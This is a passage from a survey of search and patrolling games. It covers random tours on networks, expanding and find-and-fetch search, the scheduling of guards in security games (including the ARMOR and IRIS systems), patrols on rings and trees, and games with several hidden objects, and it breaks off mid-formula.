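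Exact solutions for networks outside the weakly Eulerian class are rare, but the random tour always stays within a factor of 4/3 of the best strategy. Gluing the nodes of each block together shows that the value of any network is at least μ₁ + μ₂/2, where μ₁ is the length of its bridges and μ₂ the length of its blocks. For the upper bound, Lidbetter uses a theorem that Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger proved in 1983. In any network without bridges, some collection of cycles with no arc in common covers at least two thirds of the length. Walking these cycles once and the remaining arcs twice gives a tour of at most 4/3 of the total length. The random tour therefore takes at most μ₁ + (2/3)μ₂ on average, which is at most 4/3 of the lower bound. For three equal roads, the ratio of the random tour's time to the value is 2/1.564, or 1.28.

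Computing an exact solution is probably infeasible in general. Von Stengel and Werchner (1997), in *Complexity of Searching an Immobile Hider in a Graph*, proved that a related game is NP-hard, so an efficient method for it would also solve many problems that have no known efficient method. In their game the hider picks a node, and the searcher picks a starting node and a path of at most k nodes to maximize her probability of finding him. If k is the number of nodes, she can be certain of finding him only if some path visits every node, and deciding whether such a path exists is itself NP-hard. The game stays hard if repeat visits to a node don't count toward k, but it can be solved efficiently if k grows only logarithmically with the number of nodes. Gal's review in Alpern and colleagues cites this result for his own game too, although there the searcher has a fixed starting point and wants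 to minimize time.

### A free choice of starting point

The game on the three-road network becomes easy to solve if the searcher can start anywhere. She can walk all three roads from O to Z without repeating any, or take the same route in reverse. Choosing between the two by a coin toss gives an average search time of 3/2 wherever the hider is. The hider can guarantee an average of at least 3/2 by hiding uniformly at random, so the value is 3/2.

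Dagan and Gal introduced this version in 2008. In general the searcher takes a shortest walk that covers every arc, starting from a randomly chosen end. The walk no longer has to return to its start. If its length is μ̃, the value is between μ/2 and μ̃/2.

On a tree, μ̃/2 is the exact value. The walk covers the longest path in the tree once and everything else twice. The worked tree from Gal's game has arcs of length 3 from O to C, 1 from O to D, 2 from D to A and 3 from D to B. Its longest path runs from C to B and has length 7, so the walk has length 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. The value is 5.5, compared with 9 when the searcher has to start at O. The hider uses Gal's rule with the middle of the longest path as the root, which gives probability 7/18 for C, 11/45 for A and 11/30 for B.

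This simple strategy is also optimal on some other networks. Alpern, Vic Baston and Gal showed in *Network search games with immobile hider, without a designated searcher starting point* (2008) that a network's shape, meaning how its arcs connect regardless of their lengths, does not determine whether the strategy is optimal. In their example, arcs of length 1 join four points, and two further arcs of length r lead from one of these points to dead ends. The simple strategy is optimal when r is large, because the two long arcs dominate the search, but not when r is small. Arc lengths don't matter in Gal's theorem for a fixed start, because they don't affect whether a network is weakly Eulerian.

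Gal's review describes a similar failure for a hider who can use only certain points, such as houses along the roads. The natural tour is then the shortest one that visits all the houses. On the three-road network with many evenly spaced houses, following this tour in a random direction is not optimal. But if the houses on one road all stand close to Z, the rest of that road hardly matters, so the network is practically a ring and the random tour is optimal.

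### Uphill and downhill

So far the searcher has moved at the same speed in both directions. On hilly roads she might need longer to walk out along an arc than to come back. Alpern introduced such games for trees in 2010, and he and Lidbetter later found a formula for the value of these games.

Let τ be the time for a complete tour of the tree. For a dead end v, let δ(v) be the time from O to v minus the time from v back to O, which Lidbetter calls the height of v. Take any depth-first search and the one that visits the branches in the opposite order at every fork. Each branch that leaves the route to v comes before v in exactly one of the two searches. Together, the two searches therefore spend the tour time of all these branches once and the outward time to v twice, and the times at which they reach v add up to

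τ + δ(v).

The hider again uses the equal branch density distribution, with tour times in place of lengths. Every depth-first search then has the same expected time, and no other search is faster. Averaging the sum over his dead ends gives the value,

V = (τ + Δ)/2,

where Δ is the average height under his distribution. If out and back take equally long, all heights are 0 and the value is μ, as in Gal's game.

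A searcher who tosses a fair coin at every fork finds the hider later at high dead ends, so she has to favour the branches that lead to them. At a fork with two branches a and b, she takes a first with probability

1/2 + (Δ_a − Δ_b)/(2(τ_a + τ_b)),

where she measures the heights and tour times from the fork. Suppose the road to C in the worked tree takes 4 hours up and 2 hours down, and the other arcs take as many hours as their lengths in either direction. The height of C is 2, the hider is there with probability 1/3, and the value is (18 + 2/3)/2, or 9.33 hours. The searcher visits C first with probability 5/9. If the same road ran downhill from O, the value would be 8.67.

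Kikuta's row of cells, where each step adds 1 to the searcher's total and each examination adds c, is another game of this kind. We can represent examining a cell as a dead end that takes c to enter and 0 to leave. With n cells, the tour time is 2n + nc and every dead end has height c, so the formula gives Kikuta's value of n + (n + 1)c/2.

### Mining and rescue

In an expanding search, the searcher can resume from any point she has already reached, at no cost. Miners digging for coal are one example, since moving equipment through finished tunnels takes little time compared with digging. On a tree, this amounts to arcs that take their full length outwards and no time on the way back. The tour time is then μ, the height of a dead end is its distance from O, and the value is

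V = (μ + D)/2,

where D is the hider's average distance from O.

In find-and-fetch search, the searcher has to bring the hider back to O, as in a rescue. She searches at speed 1, returns by the shortest route at speed ρ and wants to minimize the total time. The time for bringing him back from a dead end at distance d is d/ρ, and it counts only if he is there. We can represent it by an extra arc at the dead end that takes d/ρ to enter and −d/ρ to leave. The negative time cancels the cost of the visit if he is not there. The tour time is still 2μ and the height of the dead end is 2d/ρ, so the formula becomes

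V = μ + D/ρ.

In the worked tree the hider chooses A, B and C with probabilities 4/15, 6/15 and 5/15. Their distances from O are 3, 4 and 3, so his average distance from O is 3.4. The value is (9 + 3.4)/2 = 6.2 for expanding search and 9 + 3.4 = 12.4 for find-and-fetch with ρ = 1. (The survey chapter in Alpern and colleagues gives 5.6 for expanding search because it uses the misprinted probabilities.) In both games the searcher begins at O with the branch through D with probability 8/15, and at D she visits B before A with probability 3/5.

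| Average time | Hider at A | Hider at B | Hider at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding search, fair coins | 6 | 6.5 | 6 |
| Expanding search, biased | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Find-and-fetch, fair coins | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Find-and-fetch, biased | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.4 |

The find-and-fetch formula holds only if the return speed ρ is high enough, a condition that appears in Lidbetter's paper on the random tour but not in the survey chapter. In the worked tree, the searcher should visit B before A with probability 1/2 + 1/(10ρ), which exceeds 1 if ρ is less than 1/5. At ρ = 1/10 the formula gives 43, but a hider who always chooses B can guarantee at least 4 + 40 = 44. Expanding search needs no such condition, because an average distance never exceeds the length of the branch, so the probabilities always stay between 0 and 1.

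In find-and-fetch on a tree, the searcher can simply toss a coin between a postman tour and its reverse. Lidbetter proves that her time is then at most (1 + √(1 + 1/ρ))/2 times the optimum if ρ is at least 1/3. At ρ = 1 this bound is 1.21, and in the worked tree her time is only about 5% above the optimum.

### Expanding search beyond trees

On networks without bridges, expanding search is easier to solve than walking. Such a network always has an expanding search whose reverse is also an expanding search. A searcher who chooses between the two with equal probability finds the hider in an average time of μ/2. The hider can guarantee at least this by hiding uniformly, so μ/2 is the value. On the three-road network the value is 3/2, and the searcher doesn't need Newman's detours.

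With bridges it can be harder. Alpern and Lidbetter (2016), in *Constant Factor Approximate Solutions for Expanding Search on General Networks*, solved the 2 km ring with a 1 km dead end. If the searcher starts at distance 1 − α from the junction one way round the ring and 1 + α the other way, the value is

(4 + α)/(2 + α).

The value is 2 if the searcher starts opposite the junction, and it falls towards 5/3 as her starting point approaches the junction. For a walking searcher, the value is 2 wherever on the ring she starts, and on every weakly Eulerian network it does not depend on her starting point.

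For general networks, Alpern and Lidbetter toss a coin to choose between two searches that go through the blocks in opposite directions and take the branches in opposite orders. Let μ be the total length of the network and π the greatest total length of bridges the searcher may have to cross to reach the hider. She always covers the bridges she must cross and, on average, half of the rest of the network, so her expected search time is at most (μ + π)/2. A hider who goes to the farthest dead end with probability π/μ, and otherwise hides uniformly, guarantees an expected time of at least (μ² + π²)/(2μ). The ratio of these bounds shows that the coin toss is never more than about 21% above the optimum. It is exactly optimal when there are no bridges.

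*Competitive Search in a Network* (2019) evaluates an expanding search by its competitive ratio, as Gal did for search on the line. Optimal random strategies are complicated even on a network of three arcs, so the paper gives a random strategy whose ratio is at most 5/4 times the best possible.

### Objects that are easy to miss, and closed roads

In *Optimal trade-off between speed and acuity when searching for a small object*, Alpern and Lidbetter study a searcher who can walk quickly or slowly but notices the object, such as a contact lens, only if she passes it slowly. Suppose she starts at O, one end of a 1 km road that takes her 1 hour to walk quickly or 3 hours to walk slowly. She tosses a coin to decide whether to search slowly on the way out, or walk quickly to the far end and search slowly on the way back. She finds an object x km from O after 3x hours in the first case and 1 +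 3(1 − x) hours in the second, so the average is 2 hours for every x.

On trees and weakly Eulerian networks, the value is half the time of the quickest tour that covers everything slowly at least once. Even on a tree, the hider must now use the whole network, not only the dead ends. If he always hid at the end of the 1 km road, the searcher would hurry there and find him after about an hour.

Garrec and Scarsini (2019), in *Search for an Immobile Hider on a Stochastic Network*, study a network in which each edge is open with a given probability at each step. If the edge the searcher wants is closed, she can wait or go elsewhere. When each edge is open half the time, she takes ten steps on average to cross a path of five edges. They solve the game on a line and on a circle, and prove that its value approaches that of the ordinary game as the probabilities approach 1. On trees they use a biased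 depth-first search, much like the one for hilly roads.

### A hider who builds the network

In all these games the network is given, but in 1981 Anderson studied a game in which the hider designs it, using a fixed total length of road μ. The searcher walks, does not know the network and wants to reach the hider quickly. The hider builds a single road and hides at its far end, so she must walk the whole length μ to reach him. He cannot do better, because with the random maze strategy described earlier she never needs to walk more than μ on average.

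Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Strategic hiding and exploration in networks*, make distance costly for the hider. Their example is a firm that stores sensitive data in a computer network. An intruder enters at a known point and spreads from machine to machine. The firm wants to slow her down, but its own staff also need to reach the data. In the model, the hider connects n nodes, including the entry point, and hides an object in one of them. The searcher sees only the nodes she has visited and their neighbours, and at each step she can move to any neighbour of a visited node, as in expanding search. The hider's payoff is the number of steps she needs, multiplied by a benefit A(d) that falls or stays the same as the object's distance d from the entry point increases. The searcher only wants to minimize the number of steps, so the game is generally not zero-sum.

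If the hider has only n − 1 links, he can build only a tree. The searcher then explores depth-first, choosing at random among the unvisited neighbours. If the object is in a dead end at distance d, she always visits the d nodes on the way there, counting the entry point, and each of the remaining n − 1 − d nodes comes before the object with probability 1/2. She therefore needs

(n + d − 1)/2

steps on average, whatever the rest of the tree looks like. This is the value of expanding search with μ = n − 1 and D = d.

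The hider can prevent any cleverer search from being faster by building a "palm tree", a single trunk with all the remaining nodes attached to its top as dead ends at distance d. He hides the object at a random dead end. The searcher can only climb the trunk and try the dead ends in some order until she finds it, and every order is equally good.

The hider chooses d to maximize A(d)(n + d − 1)/2. With ten nodes and a benefit per step of A(d) = 19 − d, a star, in which every node is next to the entry point (d = 1), gives him 18 × 5 = 90. A single line of ten nodes (d = 9) also gives him 10 × 9 = 90. The best palm tree has d = 5 and gives him 14 × 7 = 98.

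One extra link makes the problem much harder, because the hider can now build a cycle. Bloch and colleagues simplify the benefit to 1 up to a fixed distance d and 0 beyond it, which makes the game zero-sum. The hider can put most of the nodes on a cycle through the entry point and the object at the end of a separate short line. Two of the three links at the entry point lead into the cycle, so with probability 2/3 a depth-first searcher goes round it before she finds the object. She needs about 2n/3 steps on average instead of n/2.

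She can avoid this trap by exploring only up to distance d at first, but that rule does badly on other networks. Bloch and colleagues therefore mix it with ordinary depth-first search and a third rule. Under the third rule, once she has found the cycle, she first visits the nodes that only one path can reach. The mixture needs at most 9n/16 steps plus a number that depends only on d. Bloch and colleagues do not know whether some strategy achieves n/2 plus such a number, as depth-first search does on trees, or what the hider should build if the number of links is unlimited.

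## Guards, schedules and patrols, 2007 to 2011 and after

Unlike a searcher on a network, who looks for someone already there, a guard has to be in the right place when an attacker arrives. In a security game, a defender has m guards for n targets, with m smaller than n. She commits to a random schedule, as Maschler's inspector did. The attacker learns her probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and then strikes one target.

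The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a guard is there. A guard at that target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the game need not be zero-sum. For example, an attacker may gain publicity even if the police catch him.

### Three targets

Suppose a defender has three targets and loses 4, 2 or 1 if an attack on the first, second or third succeeds. The attacker gains what she loses, and a guard at the target prevents the loss. If she guards a target worth r with probability c, an attack there makes her lose r(1 − c) on average, and the attacker chooses the target where this is highest.

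With one guard, the defender should first protect the most valuable target. Once she covers it with probability 1/2, an attack there causes an expected loss of 2, the same as an attack on the second target. She then raises the coverage of both, keeping their expected losses equal, until the two probabilities add up to 1. They are then 2/3 and 1/3, and an attack on either target causes an expected loss of 4/3. An attack on the third target never causes a loss of more than 1, so she leaves it unguarded.

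With two guards, the defender's expected loss from an attack on either of the first two targets falls to 1 before she has used up her coverage. She then starts to cover the third target as well, and the expected loss becomes 4/7 at all three.

| Target | Loss if unguarded | Coverage, one guard | Attacker strikes here | Coverage, two guards | Attacker strikes here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 6/7 | 1/7 |
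| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/7 | 2/7 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/7 | 4/7 |

The attacker can choose probabilities that prevent her from doing better. Against two guards, he strikes each target with probability proportional to 1/r, so she loses 4/7 on average whichever target she leaves open. If she spread the guards equally, she would lose much more, 8/3 with one guard and 4/3 with two, because the attacker would always strike the first target.

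Creasey's *Two hide-search games with rapid strategies for multiple parallel searches* (2022) solves this game for any number of targets and guards, building on a hide-and-search game by Sakaguchi. To find the solution, a computer only has to sort the targets by value and run through the list, which is fast enough for choosing the movements of characters in a video game.

### From probabilities to schedules

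Ten guards can protect 100 targets in more than 17 trillion ways, so a linear program with a probability for every schedule is far too large to write out. But the defender's expected loss depends only on 100 numbers, the marginal probabilities that each target has a guard. In 2009 Christopher Kiekintveld and colleagues used this to solve large games by first computing the marginal probabilities and then looking for schedules that produce them.

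If the guards are interchangeable, the second step is easy. In the example with two guards, the coverages 6/7, 5/7 and 3/7 add up to 2, so we can lay them end to end on a line of length 2. We then draw a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and send the guards to the targets whose stretches contain u and u + 1. No stretch is longer than 1, so the guards never go to the same target, and each target gets a guard with probability equal to the length of its stretch. The guards protect targets 1 and 2 with probability 4/7, targets 1 and 3 with probability 2/7, and targets 2 and 3 with probability 1/7.

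Guards may also differ in which targets they can cover. Suppose guard B cannot work at target 1. Guard A can then cover target 1 with probability 6/7 and target 2 with probability 1/7, while B covers target 2 with probability 4/7 and target 3 with probability 3/7. The coverage is the same as before, but if the guards drew their targets independently, they would sometimes both go to target 2. The defender therefore has to coordinate them by sending B to target 3 whenever A goes to target 2.

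Such coordination is always possible if each guard covers one target at a time. In *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games* (2010), Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr derive this from a theorem of Garrett Birkhoff and von Neumann. The probabilities form a table with a row for each guard and a column for each target. If no row or column adds up to more than 1, the table is a mixture of assignments in which no two guards share a target. Their method for finding the mixture comes from a 1955 paper by Dulmage and Israel Halperin on von Neumann's game of hide-and-seek.

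In games that are not zero-sum, the defender may prefer an attack on one target to an attack on another. For each target, she solves a linear program to find her best coverage among those that lead the attacker to choose that target, and then uses the best of these solutions.

### Guards who have to follow tours

An air marshal, an armed officer who travels on passenger flights, has to fly home again, so each assignment covers at least two flights. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the marginal probabilities then overstate coverage. Flights 1 and 2 go out, and flights 3 and 4 come back. One marshal can fly 1 and 3 or 2 and 4, and another can fly 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If each tosses a coin to choose, each flight carries each marshal with probability 1/2. These probabilities add up to 1, so the linear program counts every flight as fully covered.

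Any tour of the first marshal shares a flight with any tour of the second, so together they protect at most three flights, and the highest equal probability of coverage they can give every flight is 3/4. When each guard covered a single target, the defender could rearrange the assignments so that no two guards covered the same one, but here no rearrangement can prevent the overlap.

Korzhyk and colleagues worked out which versions of the problem an efficient method can solve:

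| What a guard covers | Interchangeable guards | Guards with different options |
|---|---|---|
| One target | Efficient | Efficient |
| Up to two targets, such as an outbound and a return flight | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Any two targets that form an allowed pair | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Three or more targets | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The hard cases remain hard even if the game is zero-sum. Suppose each guard's tour covers three targets and the defender has exactly one guard for every three targets. She can prevent every attack only if some choice of tours covers each target exactly once, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

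A problem can sometimes be solved efficiently even when the linear program gives marginal probabilities that no schedule can produce. Suppose six flights form two groups of three, and each of three interchangeable marshals can fly any two flights from the same group. The linear program again gives every flight full coverage, but the marshals can protect at most five flights. The defender can still solve the problem efficiently by starting with a short list of whole schedules and repeatedly adding the most useful missing one, as Clarkson and colleagues later did for boxes. When each marshal covers two targets, finding that schedule is a matching problem, which computers solve quickly.

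### An attacker who may not be watching

The defender may not know whether the attacker has studied her schedule. If he has not, the two in effect choose simultaneously, and she should look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither gains by deviating alone. In a zero-sum game, her optimal strategies are the same whether she commits first or plays an equilibrium. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues prove in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that an optimal committed strategy is also an equilibrium strategy in security games that are not zero-sum, provided that a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it.

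The proof first shows that in a security game without commitment, the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. It then shows that an optimal committed strategy must also minimize that payoff. Otherwise, the defender could slightly increase the coverage of all the attacker's favourite targets while keeping them equally attractive and still his favourites. He would attack one of them as before, but it would be better protected. To keep the targets balanced, she may have to leave part of a guard's set uncovered, which is why the proof needs the condition.

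Commitment may still pay, as it did for Maschler's inspector, because an indifferent attacker then chooses the target that she prefers.

Without the condition, the result can fail. In an example that Korzhyk and colleagues give, a single guard protects either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together:

| Target | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
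|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to strike target 1. If she commits to guarding the first pair half the time, targets 1 and 2 are each worth 3.5 to him, he strikes target 1, and she gets 9.5. If he cannot see her schedule, she has no reason to guard targets 3 and 4, because he would never attack them. She then always guards the first pair, he strikes target 2, and she gets −2.

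If the guard could also protect target 2 alone, she could guard the pair with probability 2/3 and target 2 alone with probability 1/3. The attacker would again be indifferent. The guard would get 9.67 if he watched, and her strategy would also be an equilibrium strategy if he did not.

Air marshals have to fly complete tours, so their problem does not meet the condition. To see how much this matters, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With tours of two or three targets and a single attack, the committed strategy was not an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of the games, and it always was one when the number of possible tours was large. It failed much more often when the attacker could strike several targets at once, even if each guard covered only one. A committed defender may guard a very sensitive target to deter the attacker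 from striking it. If the attacker cannot observe her commitment, she does better to protect the targets where a guard would reduce the damage most.

### Los Angeles airport and the air marshals

Police at Los Angeles International Airport often moved their temporary checkpoints predictably from week to week, according to Security Management's *software randomizes airport patrols* (2008). In August 2007 they began using ARMOR, a University of Southern California program that chooses where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport and which terminals to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs.

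*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) describes how the program works. Officers enter the number of teams available, and formulas based on expert advice turn passenger numbers, the cost of the buildings and other factors into payoffs. The program solves a separate game for each time slot and draws a schedule at random from the solution. It also allows for several types of attacker, such as a well-financed group with a probability of 20% and amateurs with 80%. Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint at a particular place if they know something the model leaves out.

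Jain and colleagues give the example of a target where a successful attack is worth 30 to the attacker and a failed one −10. If the defender covers the target with probability c, the attacker gains 30 − 40c on average, so at a coverage of 3/4 or more, attacking is no better for him than not attacking. This calculation is only as accurate as the estimates of his payoffs, which come from the police and other experts.

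The Federal Air Marshal Service began limited use of a similar program, IRIS, in October 2009. A marshal's tour has to return to its starting city and leave enough time between flights, and there are far more flights than airport terminals. In a test with 2,571 flights in a week, officers would have had to enter 10,284 payoffs, four for each flight. The developers instead let them rate general attributes of flights, which reduced the entries to 114.

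By January 2009, police had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled. This shows that they used the program, but not that it deterred anyone. In a USC news report, James Butts, the head of the airport's police, called the six-month trial very successful, but this was his opinion, not a measurement. Serious attacks on airports are so rare that a few years without one would be little evidence that the program worked.

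The developers recognized this difficulty. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues (2009), in *Security Applications*, write that ideal controlled experiments are often impossible in such places and that laboratory experiments omit features of the real problem. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, write that the usual tests in computer science, such as running time and proofs of optimality, may be largely irrelevant. A proof shows that a schedule is best for the payoffs in the model, but the model may not describe the real attacker accurately.

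Poachers and illegal fishers offend repeatedly, so researchers have more data, and rangers can record what happened and adjust their schedules. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG)*, treat such repeated games as a separate category, in which the defender can learn from data how offenders choose their targets. They also describe a program that schedules US Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports.

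### A guard who walks

An attack may take time, so a patrolling guard can arrive before it ends. Security games leave this out by treating a guard as either at a target or not. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, model a building as n rooms joined by doors. In each period, the patroller stays in her room or moves through a door to an adjoining one. The attacker chooses a room and needs m consecutive periods there, for instance to take a painting off the wall. The patroller wins if she is in the room at any point during that time, so the value is the probability that she intercepts him when both play optimally. The game is zero-sum, so it makes no difference whether she announces her mixed strategy.

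Suppose n rooms form a ring. If the attacker chooses a room at random and attacks during a fixed stretch of m periods, the guard can visit at most m rooms in that time, so she intercepts him with probability at most m/n. If she starts in a random room and keeps walking round the ring, she visits m rooms during any attack, and the attacked room is among them with probability m/n. The value of the game is therefore m/n. With eight rooms and an attack of three periods, it is 3/8, while a guard who stayed in one random room would intercept the attacker with probability 1/8.

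The argument works for any building with a round trip that visits every room exactly once, and extra doors do not change the value. Alpern and colleagues therefore suggest that an architect should include such a round trip but need not add more connections.

A building with a lobby and seven separate wings also has eight rooms, but the patroller has to cross the lobby between wings. The attacker picks a wing at random and one of two consecutive starting times by coin toss. The patroller can reach a new wing only every other period, so she visits an average of at most 1.5 wings during a three-period attack, and the value is at most 1.5/7, or 3/14. She achieves this by visiting the wings in a fixed order from a random starting point, which takes her to each wing once every 14 periods.

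Rooms in a row are harder. With five rooms, an attack that takes three periods and a patrol that must repeat every four periods, the value is 3/7. The attacker chooses each end room with probability 3/7 and the middle room with probability 1/7. He avoids the second and fourth rooms because the patroller passes through them on her way to the ends.

### Attacks anywhere on a network

Someone can damage a pipeline at any point. In *Continuous Patrolling Games*, Alpern, Bui and colleagues study a patroller who moves at speed 1 along a network of total length μ and an attacker who chooses any point and stays there for a time α. If the attacker chooses the point uniformly at random, the patroller covers a length of at most α during the attack, so she intercepts him with probability at most α/μ. On an Eulerian network, she achieves this probability by repeating a tour that covers every arc once,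 from a random starting point.

The network of three equal roads is hard to solve as a search game but easy to patrol if attacks are short. The patroller takes road 1 out, road 2 back, road 3 out, road 1 back, road 2 out and road 3 back, then repeats. If each road has length 1, this cycle takes 6 units of time, and she passes every point twice, at least 2 units apart. If she starts at a random point in the cycle, she intercepts an attack of length α, for α up to 2, with probability 2α/6. Since μ is 3, this equals α/μ and is therefore the value.

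Dead ends need extra visits because an ordinary tour reaches each tip only once. The worked tree from Gal's game has length 9 and dead ends A, B and C, so an ordinary tour takes 18 units and an attack of length 2 at a tip meets the patroller with probability only 2/18. If she goes back and forth along the last unit of each dead end twice in a row, the circuit takes 24 units. She reaches each tip twice, 2 units apart, and intercepts an attack there with probability 4/24 = 1/6. The probability is at least as high everywhere else.

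Bui and Lidbetter (2022), in *Optimal Patrolling Strategies for Trees and Complete Networks*, proved that this kind of patrol is optimal on every tree, as Alpern and colleagues had conjectured. The value is

α/(μ + λ),

where λ is the total length of the outlying parts. A point belongs to them if cutting the tree there would leave a piece shorter than α/2. In the example, λ is 3 and the value is 2/12.

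To show that the patroller cannot do better, Bui and Lidbetter let the attacker choose his starting time at random from a very long period. In the example, he attacks each tip with probability 1/6, and otherwise he attacks a random point of the inner part, which has length 6. If an outlying part has forks, he chooses among its dead ends by Gal's equal branch density rule. For attacks lasting 8 or more, the outlying parts make up the whole tree, and he chooses among A, B and C as Gal's hider would against a searcher starting at the fork D.

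In *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026), an attack has no fixed length and does damage until the patroller discovers it. She needs time to travel between places, and while she searches the attacker's location, she finds him only at a certain rate. She chooses her patrol first, and he then picks the place where he expects to stay undiscovered longest.

### Where the two models came from

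Patrolling games developed directly from search games. Alpern and colleagues write that the theory of search games inspired their work, and they cite Alpern and Gal's 2003 book on it and the handbook chapter on inspection games by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir. Bui and Lidbetter trace the idea of density in their proof to Gal's 1979 paper. *A Graph Patrol Problem with Random Attack Times* cites two works by Alpern and Gal and the 2011 patrolling paper.

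Security games have a different origin. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011) build on work by computer scientists on how to compute the best strategy to commit to, beginning with a 2006 paper by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. The 41 references in the version quoted above include nothing by Dresher, Maschler or Gal. There is an indirect connection through a paper on commitment by von Stengel and Zamir, who also wrote on inspection games. Jain and colleagues cite inspection games as closely related to their own, but not as the source of their method.

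Alpern and colleagues contrast their zero-sum game with the model behind ARMOR and thank Milind Tambe, who led ARMOR's development, for discussions. Morton and Papadaki received support from the research centre at USC that had funded ARMOR.

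## Several hidden objects, 2010 to 2026

A rescue team after an earthquake has to find several people, whereas the searcher in the box game looks for one object and the attacker in a security game strikes one target. Each person the team finds can change where it should look next. Suppose two objects are either in boxes 1 and 2 or in boxes 3 and 4, with equal probability, and each box takes one unit of time to open. A searcher who keeps to the order 1, 2, 3, 4 needs either 2 or 4 units to find both objects, an average of 3, and no other fixed order is faster. A searcher who can adapt opens box 1 and then knows where both objects are. She needs 2 units if box 1 holds an object and 3 if it doesn't, an average of 2.5.

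Even the best fixed order is harder to find than for one object, where the searcher can simply rank the boxes by probability per unit of time. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) poses the problem of finding the best order for two objects when the searcher knows the probability that they are in each pair of boxes. If she has to find both, opening one box of a pair gains her nothing until she has opened the other.

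### Objects in different boxes

In 2013 Lidbetter solved a game in which the hider puts k objects in k different boxes. Box j takes time t_j to open, the searcher never overlooks an object, and the payoff is the time she takes to find them all. The hider would gain nothing by putting two objects in the same box, because a single look would reveal both.

His optimal strategy is to choose each set of k boxes with probability proportional to the product of their opening times. If S_k is the sum of these products over all sets of k boxes and T is the total opening time, the value is

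V = T − S_(k+1)/S_k.

For k = 1 this is the value of the single-object game.

In an example with two objects, boxes 1, 2 and 3 take 1, 2 and 3 units of time to search. The products of the times are 2 for boxes 1 and 2, 3 for boxes 1 and 3, and 6 for boxes 2 and 3, which add up to 11. The hider therefore uses these pairs with probabilities 2/11, 3/11 and 6/11. The searcher avoids opening her last box only if both objects are in the first two she opens. Leaving box 3 until last saves 3 units with probability 2/11, leaving box 2 saves 2 with probability 3/11, and leaving box 1 saves 1 with probability 6/11. The average saving is 6/11 in each case, so her expected search time is 6 − 6/11 = 60/11, or about 5.45.

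The searcher can guarantee the same average by picking two boxes at random with the hider's probabilities and opening them first. In more than half of games, she leaves the quickest box until last. With more boxes, she picks a set of k boxes in the same way, opens them in any order and then opens the others in random order.

To see why copying the hider works, suppose the searcher starts with the set H and the objects are in the set H′. She has to open every box in H or H′, and she opens each of the others with a probability that depends only on the size of the union of H and H′. Her expected time would therefore be the same if she started with H′ and the objects were in H. So when she chooses H by the hider's optimal strategy, her expected time equals that of a search starting with H′ against that strategy, and this time is V.

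Against this hider, she gains nothing by adapting. If she opens box 1 and finds an object, the other is in box 2 with probability 2/5 and in box 3 with probability 3/5. These probabilities are proportional to the opening times, as in the optimal strategy for hiding one object, so she is again indifferent. The same holds after any number of finds. If the hider can also move the remaining objects during the search, the two strategies stay optimal. But if only he can adapt, the value is generally higher.

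### Several balls in one box

Rescuers digging through a collapsed building may find one survivor without learning whether there are others underneath. Lidbetter and Lin (2017), in *Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations*, therefore let the hider put any number of his k balls in the same box. Each look in box i costs c_i and either produces one ball or shows that the box is empty.

If all looks cost 1, the hider should choose each possible placement with equal probability, and the value is k(n + k)/(k + 1). For two balls in three boxes this is 10/3, compared with 8/3 when the balls have to be in different boxes. With two balls in two boxes, the value is 8/3, or about 2.67, and after finding a ball the searcher should look in the same box again with probability 2/3. If she instead always picked at random among the boxes that may still hold a ball, she would need 2.75 looks on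 average when both balls are in the same box.

With unequal costs, the natural rule for the hider is not always optimal. Under this product rule, he chooses each placement with probability proportional to the product of the costs, counting a box's cost once for every ball in it, which leaves the searcher indifferent among all searches that avoid pointless looks. Suppose there are two balls and a look costs 10 in one box and 1 in the other. The product rule guarantees the hider an expected search cost of about 20.02. If he always puts one ball in the expensive box and places the other by the rule for a single ball, he guarantees about 20.09.

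The product rule sometimes puts both balls in the lower-cost box, where the searcher's total cost is at most 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. With two balls, the hider should avoid this placement when the lower search cost is less than about 0.618 times the higher. At that ratio, the searcher's maximum cost for this placement equals the cost the product rule guarantees. Lidbetter and Lin solved the two-box game for any number of balls. If the search costs are far enough apart, the hider puts some balls in the higher-cost box and uses the product rule for the rest.

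They also studied a searcher who counts only the cost of her looks in empty boxes, which they call her regret. If she finds five balls in the expensive box with five looks, her total cost is 50 but her regret is zero. With this payoff, the product rule is optimal for any number of boxes and balls. Putting both balls in the cheap box is now a good choice for the hider, since one look in the empty expensive box adds 10 to the searcher's regret.

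### Three boxes and 72 search trees

In August 2026 Kleiner (2026), in *An Exact Solution of the Two-Ball Multi-Look Search Game with Three Boxes*, solved the original game for two balls and three boxes with any costs a ≥ b ≥ c. Let T₁ = a + b + c, let T₂ be the sum of all products of two costs, including squares, and let T₃ be the same for three costs. The value is the largest of

V₁ = a + T₂/T₁,

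V₂ = (2T₃ − c²(a + b + 2c)) / (T₂ − c²),

V₃ = 2T₃/T₂.

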